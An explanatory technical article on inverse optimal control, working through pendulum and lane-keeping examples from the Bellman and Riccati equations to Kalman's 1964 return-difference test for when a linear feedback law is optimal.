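# Inverse optimal control: recovering the cost or reward that explains observed feedback behaviour

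## Background: feedback, costs and optimal control

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding a cost that explains how a controlled system behaves. The cost is a quantity, added up over time, that the behaviour makes as small as possible. The behaviour may be given as a feedback law (a rule that sets the input from the current state) or as a recording of states and inputs. Rudolf Kalman solved the first version, for linear systems, in 1964. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related problem in machine learning, infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Both reverse the older forward problem, in which a designer writes down the cost and computes the best behaviour from it.

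### A pendulum and its feedback law

Take a pendulum standing upside down on a motor. Let θ be its angle from upright and ω the rate at which that angle changes. Gravity pulls the pendulum further over the more it leans, and the motor applies a torque u. With time in units of √(length/g), about a third of a second for a one-metre pendulum, and torque in units of the largest torque gravity can exert, the motion obeys

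dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = sin θ + u.

Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ (at ten degrees the error is half a per cent), so engineers usually use the linear version, dω/dt = θ + u.

The pendulum is the *plant*, the system under control. The torque u is the *input*, and the pair x = (θ, ω) is the *state*. A state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum swinging up through ten degrees will move differently from one swinging down through the same angle.

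Left alone, the linear pendulum falls away from upright like e^t. An engineer could compute a schedule of torques in advance and play it back, which is *open-loop* control, but after a knock the schedule would carry on unchanged and the pendulum would fall. A *feedback law*, or *policy*, recomputes the input from the measured state. Suppose that after some trial and error the engineer settles on

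u = −3θ − 3ω.

The first term acts like a spring and the second like a brake. Substituting this law into the equation of motion gives the *closed loop*, the combined system of plant and law: dω/dt = −2θ − 3ω. Its solutions are combinations of e^(−t) and e^(−2t), so the linear pendulum returns to upright from any starting state.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. It is *stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. For a linear system, one can check this by solving the equations, as above. Most nonlinear systems cannot be solved explicitly, so the standard tool is Lyapunov's method, which is to find a function W of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. This *Lyapunov function*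 acts like stored energy. Because it keeps decreasing and is zero only at the equilibrium, the state cannot settle anywhere else.

Finding W is the hard part. For the pendulum, the obvious guess, θ² + ω², fails because its rate of change along the closed loop, −2θω − 6ω², is +0.14 at θ = 1 and ω = −0.1. The pendulum is stable even though this guess fails. The function 6θ² + 6θω + 3ω² works, since its rate of change, −12θ² − 18θω − 12ω², is negative everywhere except at upright, but not many people would guess it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe constructing Lyapunov functions as hard work that takes skill and experience, and count thousands of papers on it in adaptive control alone. Optimal control offers one systematic way to find Lyapunov functions.

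### The forward problem and the Bellman equation

A running cost ℓ(x, u) assigns a number to each state x and input u. For the pendulum it might be 3θ² + 3ω² + u², which penalizes leaning, motion and effort. The forward problem is to find, for a given plant and cost, the feedback law with the smallest total cost from every starting state.

The central object in solving it is the *value function* V(x), the smallest total cost obtainable from state x onwards. In the 1950s Richard Bellman built a method on a simple observation about it. If a path is optimal, the remainder of the path from any point along it must be optimal too, because otherwise one could splice in a cheaper ending and lower the total. When time runs in steps and the next state is f(x, u), this gives the *Bellman equation*:

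V(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) }.

The best input minimises the cost of the current step plus the value of the next state. A higher cost now can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to a state from which the remaining cost is low.

An example from Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, illustrates the equation. Let the next state be x + u and the cost of each step be x² + u², with no cost on the final state. Working backwards from the end, suppose the value of the next state is p times its square. Minimising x² + u² + p(x + u)² over u gives u = −p x/(1 + p), and the value one step earlier is (1 + p/(1 + p))x². Starting from p = 0, the coefficients are 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, converging to 1.618. Far from the final step, the feedback law therefore stops changing, and each step removes about 62 per cent of the remaining error.

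### Continuous time: the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u), apply the same reasoning to a very short interval h. The controller pays about hℓ(x, u), and the value changes by about h∇V·f(x, u), where ∇V lists the slopes of V in each state direction. Put both into the Bellman equation, cancel V(x) from the two sides and divide by h. What remains is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation*:

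0 = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + ∇V(x)·f(x, u) }.

This form applies to problems with no deadline. With a deadline, V also depends on time, and the term ∂V/∂t is added to the right-hand side.

In many mechanical systems the input enters linearly, dx/dt = f₀(x) + G(x)u, and effort has a quadratic price, so that ℓ = L(x) + u'Ru (the prime marks a transpose, and u'Ru is a weighted sum of products of the inputs). Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero then gives

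u = −½ R⁻¹ G(x)' ∇V(x).

So the optimal input is the downhill slope of the value function in the directions the actuators can push. Observing an optimal input amounts to measuring part of that slope, and much of inverse optimal control uses this relation.

The HJB equation also gives a sufficient condition for optimality. If a smooth function V solves it and is zero at the equilibrium, the minimum of ℓ + dV/dt over inputs is zero, so ℓ is at least −dV/dt for any input. Integrating this inequality along a trajectory that ends at the equilibrium shows that the total cost is at least V at the starting state. The minimising law attains this bound if it drives the state to the equilibrium, and it is then optimal among all laws that do so.

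Solving the equation from scratch is harder. Lee calculates that a grid with 101 points per coordinate has 10,201 points for two state variables and more than a trillion for six, the number for a robot arm with three joints. The value function may also have corners, where its slope is undefined.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

One large family of problems escapes these difficulties. Let the plant be linear and the cost quadratic:

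dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  cost = ∫ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt.

The symmetric matrix Q prices deviations of the state and R prices effort. The first term may be zero for some states but never negative, while R must charge something for every nonzero input. Try a quadratic value function, V(x) = x'Px. The HJB equation then collapses into an equation between matrices, the *algebraic Riccati equation*,

A'P + PA − PBR⁻¹B'P + Q = 0,

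and the optimal law is linear: u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹B'P. This is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). Tedrake (2009), in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*, called it the most important and influential result in optimal control theory to date.

Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, report that Kalman dated this problem to Wiener and Hall in about 1943. Solutions before Kalman's 1960 paper used frequency responses and did not lead easily to efficient algorithms, particularly for plants with several inputs. Kalman formulated the problem in terms of the system's state and gave the solution as a Riccati equation that a digital computer could solve. Engineers on the Apollo programme adopted the theory almost at once.

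With a single state, school algebra is enough. Take dx/dt = ax + u with cost qx² + u². Fixing the price of effort at one loses nothing, because multiplying the whole cost by a constant does not change which input is cheapest. The Riccati equation becomes 2ap − p² + q = 0, and since B and R are both one, the gain k equals p:

k = a + √(a² + q).

The closed loop is dx/dt = −√(a² + q) x, which is stable for any positive q. With a = 1 and q = 3, the gain is 3, and the state, which would grow like e^t without feedback, follows dx/dt = −2x.

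It is worth checking directly that no other input does better. With V = 3x², the running cost plus the rate of change of V is

3x² + u² + 6x(x + u) = (u + 3x)².

For any input that brings the state to zero, the total cost is therefore 3x₀², where x₀ is the starting state, plus the integral of (u + 3x)². The law u = −3x makes the integral zero, and any other such input raises the cost by the value of the integral. The Riccati equation has a second root, p = −1. This root gives u = x and a closed loop that grows like e^(2t), so we discard it and keep the *stabilising* solution.

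For the pendulum with the cost 3θ² + 3ω² + u², solving the Riccati equation gives the value function V = 6θ² + 6θω + 3ω² and the law u = −3θ − 3ω. This is the law the engineer found by trial and error, and V is the Lyapunov function that was hard to guess. Along any optimal trajectory, V decreases at a rate equal to the running cost, so V proves stability whenever both are positive away from the equilibrium. That result is general, but the match with the engineer's law came from a convenient choice of numbers. Determining whether a given law is optimal for any sensible cost is non-trivial.

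An optimal controller does not always stabilise the plant. Lee gives an example with two states, one growing and one decaying, and a cost that penalises only the decaying one. If only the growing state starts away from zero, applying no input gives zero cost, so the optimal controller lets that state grow without bound. *Stabilisability* and *detectability* together rule out such cases. Stabilisability means that the input can influence every motion that does not die out by itself, and detectability means that every such motion eventually affects the state cost. If both hold and R is positive, the Riccati equation has exactly one positive semidefinite stabilising solution.

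These guarantees also depend on the model's accuracy. For a nonlinear plant, LQR applies to a linear approximation. The page *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes this for a double pendulum held upright. A large enough push moves the real pendulum outside the region where the approximation is accurate. LQR tolerates moderate errors in the plant model. For a single input, its *return difference*, one plus the loop's frequency response, has magnitude at least one at every frequency, as *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains. Kalman's 1964 theorem turned that property into a test for whether a linear law is optimal. The guarantee no longer holds when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Control engineers have seen enough theoretically optimal designs prove fragile in practice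 that they treat optimality as secondary to stability, as Vernade and colleagues put it.

### Markov decision processes and the vocabulary of rewards

Reinforcement learning also grew out of Bellman's work, but it usually starts from a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities Pr(s⁺ | s, a) for the next state s⁺, and a *reward* r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy may be random, giving a probability for each action. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards.

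Many of these problems have no end, so the sum could be infinite. The usual remedy is *discounting*: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, for some γ between zero and one. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s⁺ | s, a) V(s⁺) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states.

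Discounting can change which behaviour is optimal. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example with six squares in a row, numbered 0 to 5, and a goal at square 5. A step from square x costs x + 1, and a robot at square 0 can push against the wall forever at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 15 and staying put costs an infinite amount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal robot never leaves. At γ = 0.95, walking costs about 13.1 and staying costs 20, so walking is optimal. Anyone who infers a reward from behaviour must therefore know the discount factor or infer it too.

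A cost problem can be turned into a reward problem by reversing the sign of every step's cost and maximising instead of minimising. Georgiev and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policies the same, provided the total is linear in the step costs, as ordinary and discounted sums are. The remaining differences are mostly in vocabulary, and *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists many of the equivalent terms.

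| Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Plant | Environment |
| Controller | Agent |
| State x | State s |
| Input u | Action a |
| Feedback law u = μ(x) | Policy π(a \| s) |
| Dynamics f(x, u), often with added noise | Transition probabilities Pr(s⁺ \| s, a) |
| Running cost ℓ | Reward r = −ℓ |
| Total cost, to minimise | Return, to maximise |
| Optimal cost-to-go | Optimal value function, with the sign reversed |

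The symbol Q regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it usually stands for the value of taking a particular action in a particular state, whereas in LQR it is the matrix that weights the state in the cost function.

All of this assumes that someone can write down the cost, which is often the hardest part. Georgiev and colleagues complain that designers invent rewards and adjust them until the robot does what they intended. Behaviour is easier to obtain, since one can record a skilled pilot or a walking person without knowing what either is minimising. In the scalar example, an observer who knows that a = 1 and measures a gain of 3 can solve 3 = 1 + √(1 + q) to get q = 3.

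## The different problems called inverse optimal control

Four different tasks are called inverse optimal control or something similar. The observer who worked out q = 3 from a gain of 3 knew the whole feedback law, and knew in advance that the cost had the form qx² + u². Many papers on inverse optimal control start with less. In some, only a recording of the behaviour is available. In others, there is no behaviour yet because the controller is still being designed. Two recent papers trace the subject back to a problem with no cost in it.

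| Problem | Starting point | Goal | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a law | A plant and a feedback law | All costs, within some class, for which the law is optimal | Usually stability; optimality is the open question |
| Estimating a cost | A plant and recorded states and inputs | The cost that best explains the recording | Optimality, at least approximately |
| Inverse optimal design | A plant | A stabilising law and a sensible cost that it minimises | Stability by construction; optimality needs a proof |
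| Inverse control | A plant and a desired or measured output | The inputs that produce the output | Neither |

A driver keeping to a lane can illustrate all four. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, v the rate at which that distance changes, and u the sideways acceleration that the steering produces. For small corrections at constant speed,

dy/dt = v,  dv/dt = u.

Suppose the driver steers by u = −y − 2v. A car that starts one metre off centre, travelling parallel to the lane, then returns towards the centre without overshooting and is about nine centimetres from it after four seconds.

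### From a feedback law to its costs

Write the driver's law as u = −k₁y − k₂v and look for a cost q₁y² + q₂v² + u² that it minimises. For a stable loop, the Riccati equation gives

q₁ = k₁²,  q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁,

so the driver's gains of 1 and 2 correspond to the cost y² + 2v² + u². Other costs fit equally well. Since v is the rate of change of y, the product yv is the rate of change of y²/2, and its integral over any path that ends at the lane centre depends only on where the path began. Adding a multiple of yv to the cost therefore leaves the best steering unchanged. Any cost y² + 2cyv + 2v² + u² with c between −√2 and √2 leads to the same law, and within those limits the charge for being off centre stays positive.

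This is why Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, looked for every cost that makes a given law optimal. For a linear plant and a quadratic cost with a fixed weight on effort, Casti found that the cost is unique only when the plant has as many independent inputs as state variables. The scalar example meets this condition, but the car doesn't, because it has two state variables and one input.

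Casti's method also applies to nonlinear plants. It uses the HJB equation, but since the law u = μ(x) is already known, there is no minimisation left to carry out. For a problem with no deadline, two conditions remain:

0 = ℓ(x, μ(x)) + ∇V(x)·f(x, μ(x)),

0 = ∂ℓ/∂u + (∂f/∂u)'∇V, evaluated at u = μ(x).

The first equation means that the value falls at the rate at which the driver incurs cost, and the second that a small change of input brings no gain. The unknowns are now ℓ and V, and both equations are linear in them, which makes the inverse problem easier in this respect than the forward one. However, the equations have a great many solutions. Casti concedes that the general equation is of limited use until the form of the cost is narrowed down.

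### From recordings to a cost

A researcher who has only the car's sensor log can find the gains k₁ and k₂ from two readings if the log is free of noise and the control law is linear. At the start y = 1, v = 0 and u = −1, so k₁ = 1. One second later y = 0.74, v = −0.37 and u = 0, so k₂ = 2. Real logs contain sensor noise and the driver's lapses, so the researcher can only look for the cost that fits best.

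*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) defines the problem formally. Given a set of observed trajectories with their inputs, a known plant, and a "dictionary" of admissible running costs, the task is to find a cost in the dictionary for which every observed trajectory is optimal. In many methods the dictionary consists of weighted sums of known functions, or *features*, and only the weights are unknown. Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control*, also write the cost-to-go as a weighted sum of features. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) lists recent applications, including learning driving styles, modelling human movement and inferring what an aircraft intends to do.

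A recording contains less information than a control law because it covers only the states that the driver visited. A driver who stays within 30 centimetres of the centre provides no direct evidence about steering at two metres, so any conclusion about that comes from the assumed form of the cost. However, *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) points out that starting from trajectories removes a difficulty of the forward problem. The researcher does not have to prove that an optimal trajectory exists, because the recorded ones are assumed to be optimal.

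Besides the cost, the unknowns can include the constraints and any switch between objectives. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) illustrates this with the brachistochrone, the classical problem of finding the curve down which a particle slides from one point to another in the least time. It computes a set of optimal paths for each of six versions, which differ in their objectives, their constraints and whether the objective switches partway. The inverse task is to recover the underlying problem from noisy observations of those paths. Similarly, one fixed cost may not explain the whole journey of a driver who holds the centre on straight roads but cuts corners.

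### A stabilising law and a cost to match

In the design problem there is no driver to observe. An engineer is building a lane-keeping assistant and wants a law that certainly returns the car to the centre. Suppose the engineer picks the energy-like function W = 2y² + 2yv + 2v² and steers down its slope:

u = −½ ∂W/∂v = −y − 2v.

W falls along every trajectory, so the loop is stable. Putting W into the HJB equation as the value function and solving for the running cost gives y² + 2v² + u². Every weight is positive, so the assistant minimises a cost that an engineer might reasonably have chosen.

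This does not always work. The law u = −y − v also returns the car to the centre, with some overshoot, but the formula for q₂ gives 1 − 2 = −1, a negative weight that rewards sideways motion. Changing the weight on effort only rescales the −1, and adding a multiple of yv to the cost does not affect it. So although the law is stable, no quadratic cost of this kind with a non-negative state term makes it optimal.

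*An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems* (2010) describes the aim as finding a controller and a cost together. It reviews two earlier methods that need a *control Lyapunov function*, an energy-like function that some available input can always reduce, and a stabilising law of a particular form. The approach goes back at least to *On the Optimal Angular Velocity Control of Asymmetrical Space Vehicles* (Debs and Athans, 1968), which used the inverse problem to derive linear and nonlinear feedback laws that stop a spacecraft's rotation.

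### Inverse control

The last problem involves no cost. Suppose an automated car has to move 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane in T seconds, along the smooth path

y = 3.5 (t/T − sin(2πt/T)/2π).

Differentiating twice gives the required acceleration, which peaks at about 22/T². A five-second manoeuvre needs a gentle 0.9 m/s², but a one-second manoeuvre needs 22 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. The calculation gives the steering and shows whether the path is feasible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would prefer that path.

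The output can also be a measurement. Trujillo defines a "general inverse problem" in which engineers measure some of the state variables and want to find the forcing functions that produced them, with examples from heat conduction and structural dynamics. Trujillo computes these inputs with dynamic programming, Bellman's optimisation method, but does not assume that the physical system itself is minimising a cost.

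### Why the class of costs needs limits

A driver who steers by u = y always steers away from the centre, and from almost any starting state the car leaves the road at an exponentially growing rate. Yet this law is optimal for the cost (u − y)², because it keeps that cost at zero, its minimum. The same construction makes any law μ optimal, with the cost (u − μ(x))², and any recording, with the squared difference between the input and the recorded input at each moment. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the theory to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* and noted that even an unstable system counts as optimal if the loss function can be chosen freely.

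Some natural restrictions on the cost are too weak to help. Casti suggests requiring the cost to be strictly convex in the input to avoid degenerate cases. This excludes a constant cost, for which every input is equally good, but still allows (u − y)². The problem is the cross term −2uy in its expansion, which multiplies the input by the state. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that if a quadratic cost may include such cross terms, every linear system with memoryless feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also include derivatives of the input, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with their own internal dynamics.

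Banning cross terms between input and state still does not rule out the runaway law. For that law, k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0, and the formulas for the weights give q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2, the same cost that explains the careful driver. The runaway law corresponds to another root of the same Riccati equation, like the discarded root in the scalar example, and only the requirement of stability excludes it.

Kalman therefore worked under restrictive conditions, which Obermayer and Muckler list. The plant and the law are linear with constant coefficients, the cost is quadratic, there is one input, and the controller can measure every state variable. The plant must be *controllable*, meaning that some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The system must also be *observable*, which for a feedback law means that every change of state affects the feedback. Kalman showed that under these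 conditions an optimal law is always stable. Obermayer and Muckler adopted the conditions but admitted that they exclude many interesting problems.

The other two problems that involve a cost also need limits on that cost. In estimation, the dictionary or list of features sets the limits. In design, the cost must be "sensible", meaning that it penalises both deviation and effort. Otherwise every stabilising law would qualify as optimal, and the proof of optimality would be worthless.

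These limits are partly a matter of convenience, so one should not read too much into the form of the recovered cost. Obermayer and Muckler cite Sherman's 1958 result that, for Gaussian signals, the predictor with the smallest mean squared error is also the best under any symmetric measure that increases with the size of the error. Finding a quadratic cost for a driver is thus weak evidence that the driver minds squared errors in particular.

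### Stability and optimality as assumptions

*Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) describes inverse optimal control as estimating rewards from observed states and inputs, "assuming closed-loop stability and/or policy optimality". Assuming stability supports quite different inferences from assuming optimality.

A researcher who assumes optimality treats the driver's steering as the solution of a minimisation problem and any mismatch as noise. This does not require assuming stability. Lee's example of an unpenalised growing state showed that optimal behaviour can be unstable, and a ten-second recording of an optimal swerve around a pothole may not show whether the car would eventually settle. An engineer who assumes only stability knows that the car returns to the centre, but not that it does so optimally.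 There may be no sensible quadratic cost to find, as the law u = −y − v demonstrates.

Assuming optimality is riskier than claiming stability. If the driver was tired or distracted, the estimation method still returns the best-fitting cost, and a poor fit may be the only warning. A mistaken claim of stability is easier to catch if the plant model is good, because the proof or a simulation will fail.

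### Two origin stories

According to De Lellis and colleagues, inverse optimal control began as a way to find control functions that produce observed outputs. Garrabé and colleagues add that engineers soon noticed that even simple outputs often required infeasible controls, as the one-second lane change does. Both papers are describing inverse control rather than inverse optimal control. They share an author, Giovanni Russo, and cite the same history of the field, so their accounts are hardly independent.

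That history is Bryson (1996), *Optimal control*. Its abstract follows the forward problem from the calculus of variations in the seventeenth century, through Bellman and Pontryagin, to the robust designs of the 1980s, but doesn't mention an inverse problem. Bryson's earlier overview of aerospace applications, which Kant published in *Theory and Applications of Optimal Control in Aerospace Systems* (1981), doesn't mention one either. The same volume includes a chapter by Meyer and Cicolani on using the inverses of nonlinear systems in automatic flight control. Aerospace engineers were therefore working on inverse control, and the story may well be accurate about that. But inverse control inverts the plant model to compute inputs from outputs, which is a different problem from inverting the optimisation to recover a cost from behaviour, as inverse optimal control does.

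Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criteria that make a given policy optimal under given constraints, and solved some simple cases. Kalman's paper on linear systems followed a year later. The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is related but much older. The problem is to determine whether a given differential equation describes the curves that minimise some integral, or at least make it stationary. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization* (2014) dates it to the nineteenth century and notes that the calculus of variations corresponds to the special plant dx/dt = u, in which the input is the velocity.

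Dissatisfaction with the forward problem partly motivated Kalman. By the early 1960s a computer program could compute the optimal law for any weights an engineer entered, but Obermayer and Muckler report that designers used it by trial and error, adjusting the weights until the result looked good. The real criterion was therefore the designer's judgment. A single number could also hardly express everything that mattered about performance, so there seemed little point in perfecting a law for one arbitrary cost. Kalman acknowledged these objections and proposed studying all the costs at once, which might make it possible to "discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws" and to separate the laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not.

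## When a linear feedback law is optimal for some cost

Kalman's 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gives a test for optimality based on the loop's frequency response. The paper assumes the restrictive setting described earlier: a linear plant, a linear feedback law and a quadratic cost, all with constant coefficients, plus a single input and a fully measured state. In that setting, a stable law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency.

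"Optimal" here means optimal for some cost ∫ (x'Qx + u²) dt, where the state term x'Qx is never negative and no term multiplies the input by the state. Dropping either restriction changes which laws count as optimal.

### What the return difference measures

If we cut the lane-keeping loop where the steering command enters the car and feed in a sine wave of frequency ω, the car moves and the feedback law computes a command from the motion. (From here on, ω is a frequency in radians per unit time, not the pendulum's angular rate.) That command returns to the other side of the cut as a sine wave of the same frequency but a different size and timing. We write the returned wave as −L(jω) times the injected one, where L(jω) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the change in size and whose angle gives the shift in timing. The injected wave minus the returned wave is 1 + L(jω) times the injected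 wave, so 1 + L(jω) is called the return difference.

For a plant dx/dt = Ax + bu and a law u = −k'x, with the gains collected in a column k, the formula is

L(s) = k'(sI − A)⁻¹b, evaluated at s = jω.

If the plant is unstable, nobody could run the experiment with the loop cut, but the formula still defines L.

Now close the loop and let a gust add a disturbance d to the steering. The car receives d + u, and the law responds with u = −L(d + u), so the total is

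d + u = d/(1 + L).

The magnitude of the return difference is therefore the factor by which feedback shrinks a disturbance before it reaches the plant. Feedback reduces the effect of component errors by the same factor, so if the plant's gain is off by one per cent, the closed-loop response is off by about 1/|1 + L| per cent. An optimal law never makes either problem worse at any frequency. Designers of feedback amplifiers wanted this property long before anyone wrote down a quadratic cost. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, point out that the optimality test and the classical condition for reducing sensitivity are the same inequality. Kalman called the theorem "a beautifully simple connecting link" between optimal and classical control, and remarked that optimal control theory had ignored frequency-domain ideas until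 very recently.

### From the Riccati equation to the test

The proof that every optimal law passes takes a few lines of algebra, which Anderson and Moore (1971), in *Linear Optimal Control*, carry out for any number of inputs. With one input and the price of effort set to one, the optimal gains are k = Pb and the Riccati equation is A'P + PA − kk' + Q = 0. Rearrange it as

−A'P − PA = Q − kk'.

Subtract sP and add it back on the left, which changes nothing:

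(−sI − A')P + P(sI − A) = Q − kk'.

Let φ(s) = (sI − A)⁻¹b, the response of the state to the input, so that L(s) = k'φ(s). Multiply the equation by φ(−s)' on the left and by φ(s) on the right. In the first term, φ(−s)'(−sI − A') collapses to b', leaving b'Pφ(s), which is L(s). In the second, (sI − A)φ(s) collapses to b, leaving φ(−s)'Pb, which is L(−s). So

L(s) + L(−s) = φ(−s)'Qφ(s) − L(−s)L(s).

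Move the product to the left and add one to both sides:

[1 + L(−s)][1 + L(s)] = 1 + φ(−s)'Qφ(s).

At s = jω, changing the sign of s is the same as taking the complex conjugate, so the left side is a squared magnitude:

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + φ(jω)\*Qφ(jω),

where the star marks the conjugate transpose. Since Q never charges a negative amount, the last term cannot be negative, and the return difference is at least one. The matrix P, which is usually the hard thing to find, has dropped out. What remains connects the plant, the law and the state cost.

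Proving the converse requires constructing a Q. The return difference is a ratio of two polynomials, 1 + L(s) = c(s)/o(s), as Chen recalls in *On the Robustness of the Linear Quadratic Regulator via Perturbation Analysis* (2014). The roots of o are the growth rates of the plant without feedback, and the roots of c are those of the closed loop. If the law passes the test, |c(jω)|² − |o(jω)|² is never negative. Because this difference is also a polynomial in ω², it can be written as |m(jω)|² for some real polynomial m. If the plant is controllable, there is a vector d for which d'φ(s) = m(s)/o(s), and we can then take Q = dd'.

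It remains to check that this Q leads back to the law in question. The stabilising LQR law for Q has a closed-loop polynomial whose squared magnitude is |o|² + |m|², by the identity above, and this equals |c|². Two polynomials with the same leading coefficient and all their roots on the stable side must be identical if their magnitudes agree at every frequency. With one input, the closed-loop polynomial also fixes the gains. The LQR law is therefore the law that the test was applied to. The stability assumption does real work here: without it, c could have a root on the wrong side and still have the right magnitude. (The Q built this way is usually one of many.)

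### A gap between stable and optimal

The smallest example is a plant with one state, dx/dt = ax + u, with a positive so that the state grows when left alone. Under u = −kx the closed loop is dx/dt = (a − k)x, which is stable as soon as k exceeds a. The Riccati equation with p = k gives the state weight

q = k² − 2ak = k(k − 2a),

and this is non-negative only when k is at least 2a. Every gain between a and 2a stabilises the plant and minimises no cost of the form qx² + u² with q ≥ 0.

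The return difference shows what is wrong with those gains. Its squared magnitude is

|1 + L(jω)|² = (ω² + (k − a)²)/(ω² + a²),

which is at least one exactly when k − a is at least a. Take a = 1 and k = 1.5. The state dies away like e^(−t/2), so the law does its job, but a constant disturbance d settles into a total input of −2d. Feedback has doubled it. With k = 3, the gain from the earlier example, the total is −d/2.

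At k = 2a, q is zero and the cost is effort alone. Applying no input would minimise this cost, so the law is optimal only among inputs that bring the state to zero. The law does this with the least effort by turning a growth rate of a into a decay rate of a.

If the plant is stable (a < 0), any non-negative k is optimal for some cost, including k = 0. Laws with k between a and zero are not optimal for any such cost. They push in the direction of the error, which slows its natural decay but does not stop it.

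### Gain and phase margins

Engineers use two measures of how much error a feedback loop can tolerate. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Anderson and Moore give the full geometric argument that derives both from the return-difference condition.

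The *Nyquist plot* is the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs over all frequencies. The distance from the point −1 to L(jω) is |1 + L(jω)|. For an optimal law this distance is at least one, so the plot stays out of the disc of radius one centred on −1, though it may touch the edge. Nyquist's criterion says the closed loop is stable when the plot circles −1 anticlockwise as many times as the plant has unstable roots.

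Suppose the actuator delivers β times the intended input. The scaled plot circles −1 as often as the original plot circles −1/β. For any β above one half, −1/β lies between −2 and 0, inside the disc that the original plot cannot enter. The original plot therefore circles −1/β as often as it circles −1, so an optimal law keeps the loop stable for every such β, however large.

A lag rotates the plot clockwise about the origin, so only points at distance one from the origin can land on −1. The optimal plot contains only those that lie outside the unit disc around −1. The unit circles around the origin and −1 cross at two points, each of which forms an equilateral triangle with the two centres. The nearest permitted point is therefore 60 degrees of rotation from −1, and the loop stays stable under any smaller lag.

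The Lyapunov function from the Riccati equation gives the gain result again without any pictures. With V = x'Px and the input −βk'x,

dV/dt = −x'Qx − (2β − 1)(k'x)²,

so V cannot rise while β is at least one half. Nothing in this line requires β to be constant. The factor may drift with temperature or depend on the size of the command, which is part of the reason that LQR designs cope with quite large nonlinearities in their actuators.

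The one-state plant shows that neither margin can be improved in general. With a = 1 and k = 2, halving the gain brings the loop to the edge of stability, and the phase margin is exactly 60 degrees. With k = 3, the phase margin is about 70 degrees, and the loop can tolerate a delay of 0.43 time units.

### The car and the pendulum

For the lane-keeping car, dy/dt = v and dv/dt = u, any positive gains k₁ and k₂ in u = −k₁y − k₂v make the loop stable. Its return difference satisfies

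|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴.

The last term dominates at low frequencies and the middle term at high frequencies, so the expression stays at or above one at every frequency only if k₂² is at least 2k₁. The two numerators are the weights on speed and position that the Riccati equation gave earlier.

The gains (1, 2) pass the test because |1 + L| = 1 + 1/ω², which is above one at every frequency. The gains (1, 1), which earlier led to a negative weight on speed, stabilise the car but fail the test. Their return difference is below one for all ω above 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.87, at ω = √2. A gust oscillating at that frequency moves the car about 15 per cent more than it would with no driver. Stability therefore does not imply optimality here either, even though this plant, unlike the earlier one, does not diverge exponentially without control.

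The *damping ratio* of this loop is k₂/(2√k₁), so the condition k₂² ≥ 2k₁ requires it to be at least 0.71. Anderson and Moore mention a damping ratio of about 0.7 as the traditional target for a fast response without excessive overshoot. In the theorem this value is a minimum, so even a sluggish, heavily damped driver is optimal for some cost, while no cost makes a driver with a damping ratio slightly below the minimum optimal.

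Stability margins alone cannot establish that a feedback law is optimal. With gains (1, 1.3), the car stays stable for every positive gain factor and has a phase margin of 62 degrees, both better than the guarantee for optimal laws. But the law is not optimal, because 1.3² is 1.69 and optimality requires at least 2. The margins depend only on particular points of the Nyquist plot, while the theorem's condition applies to the whole plot.

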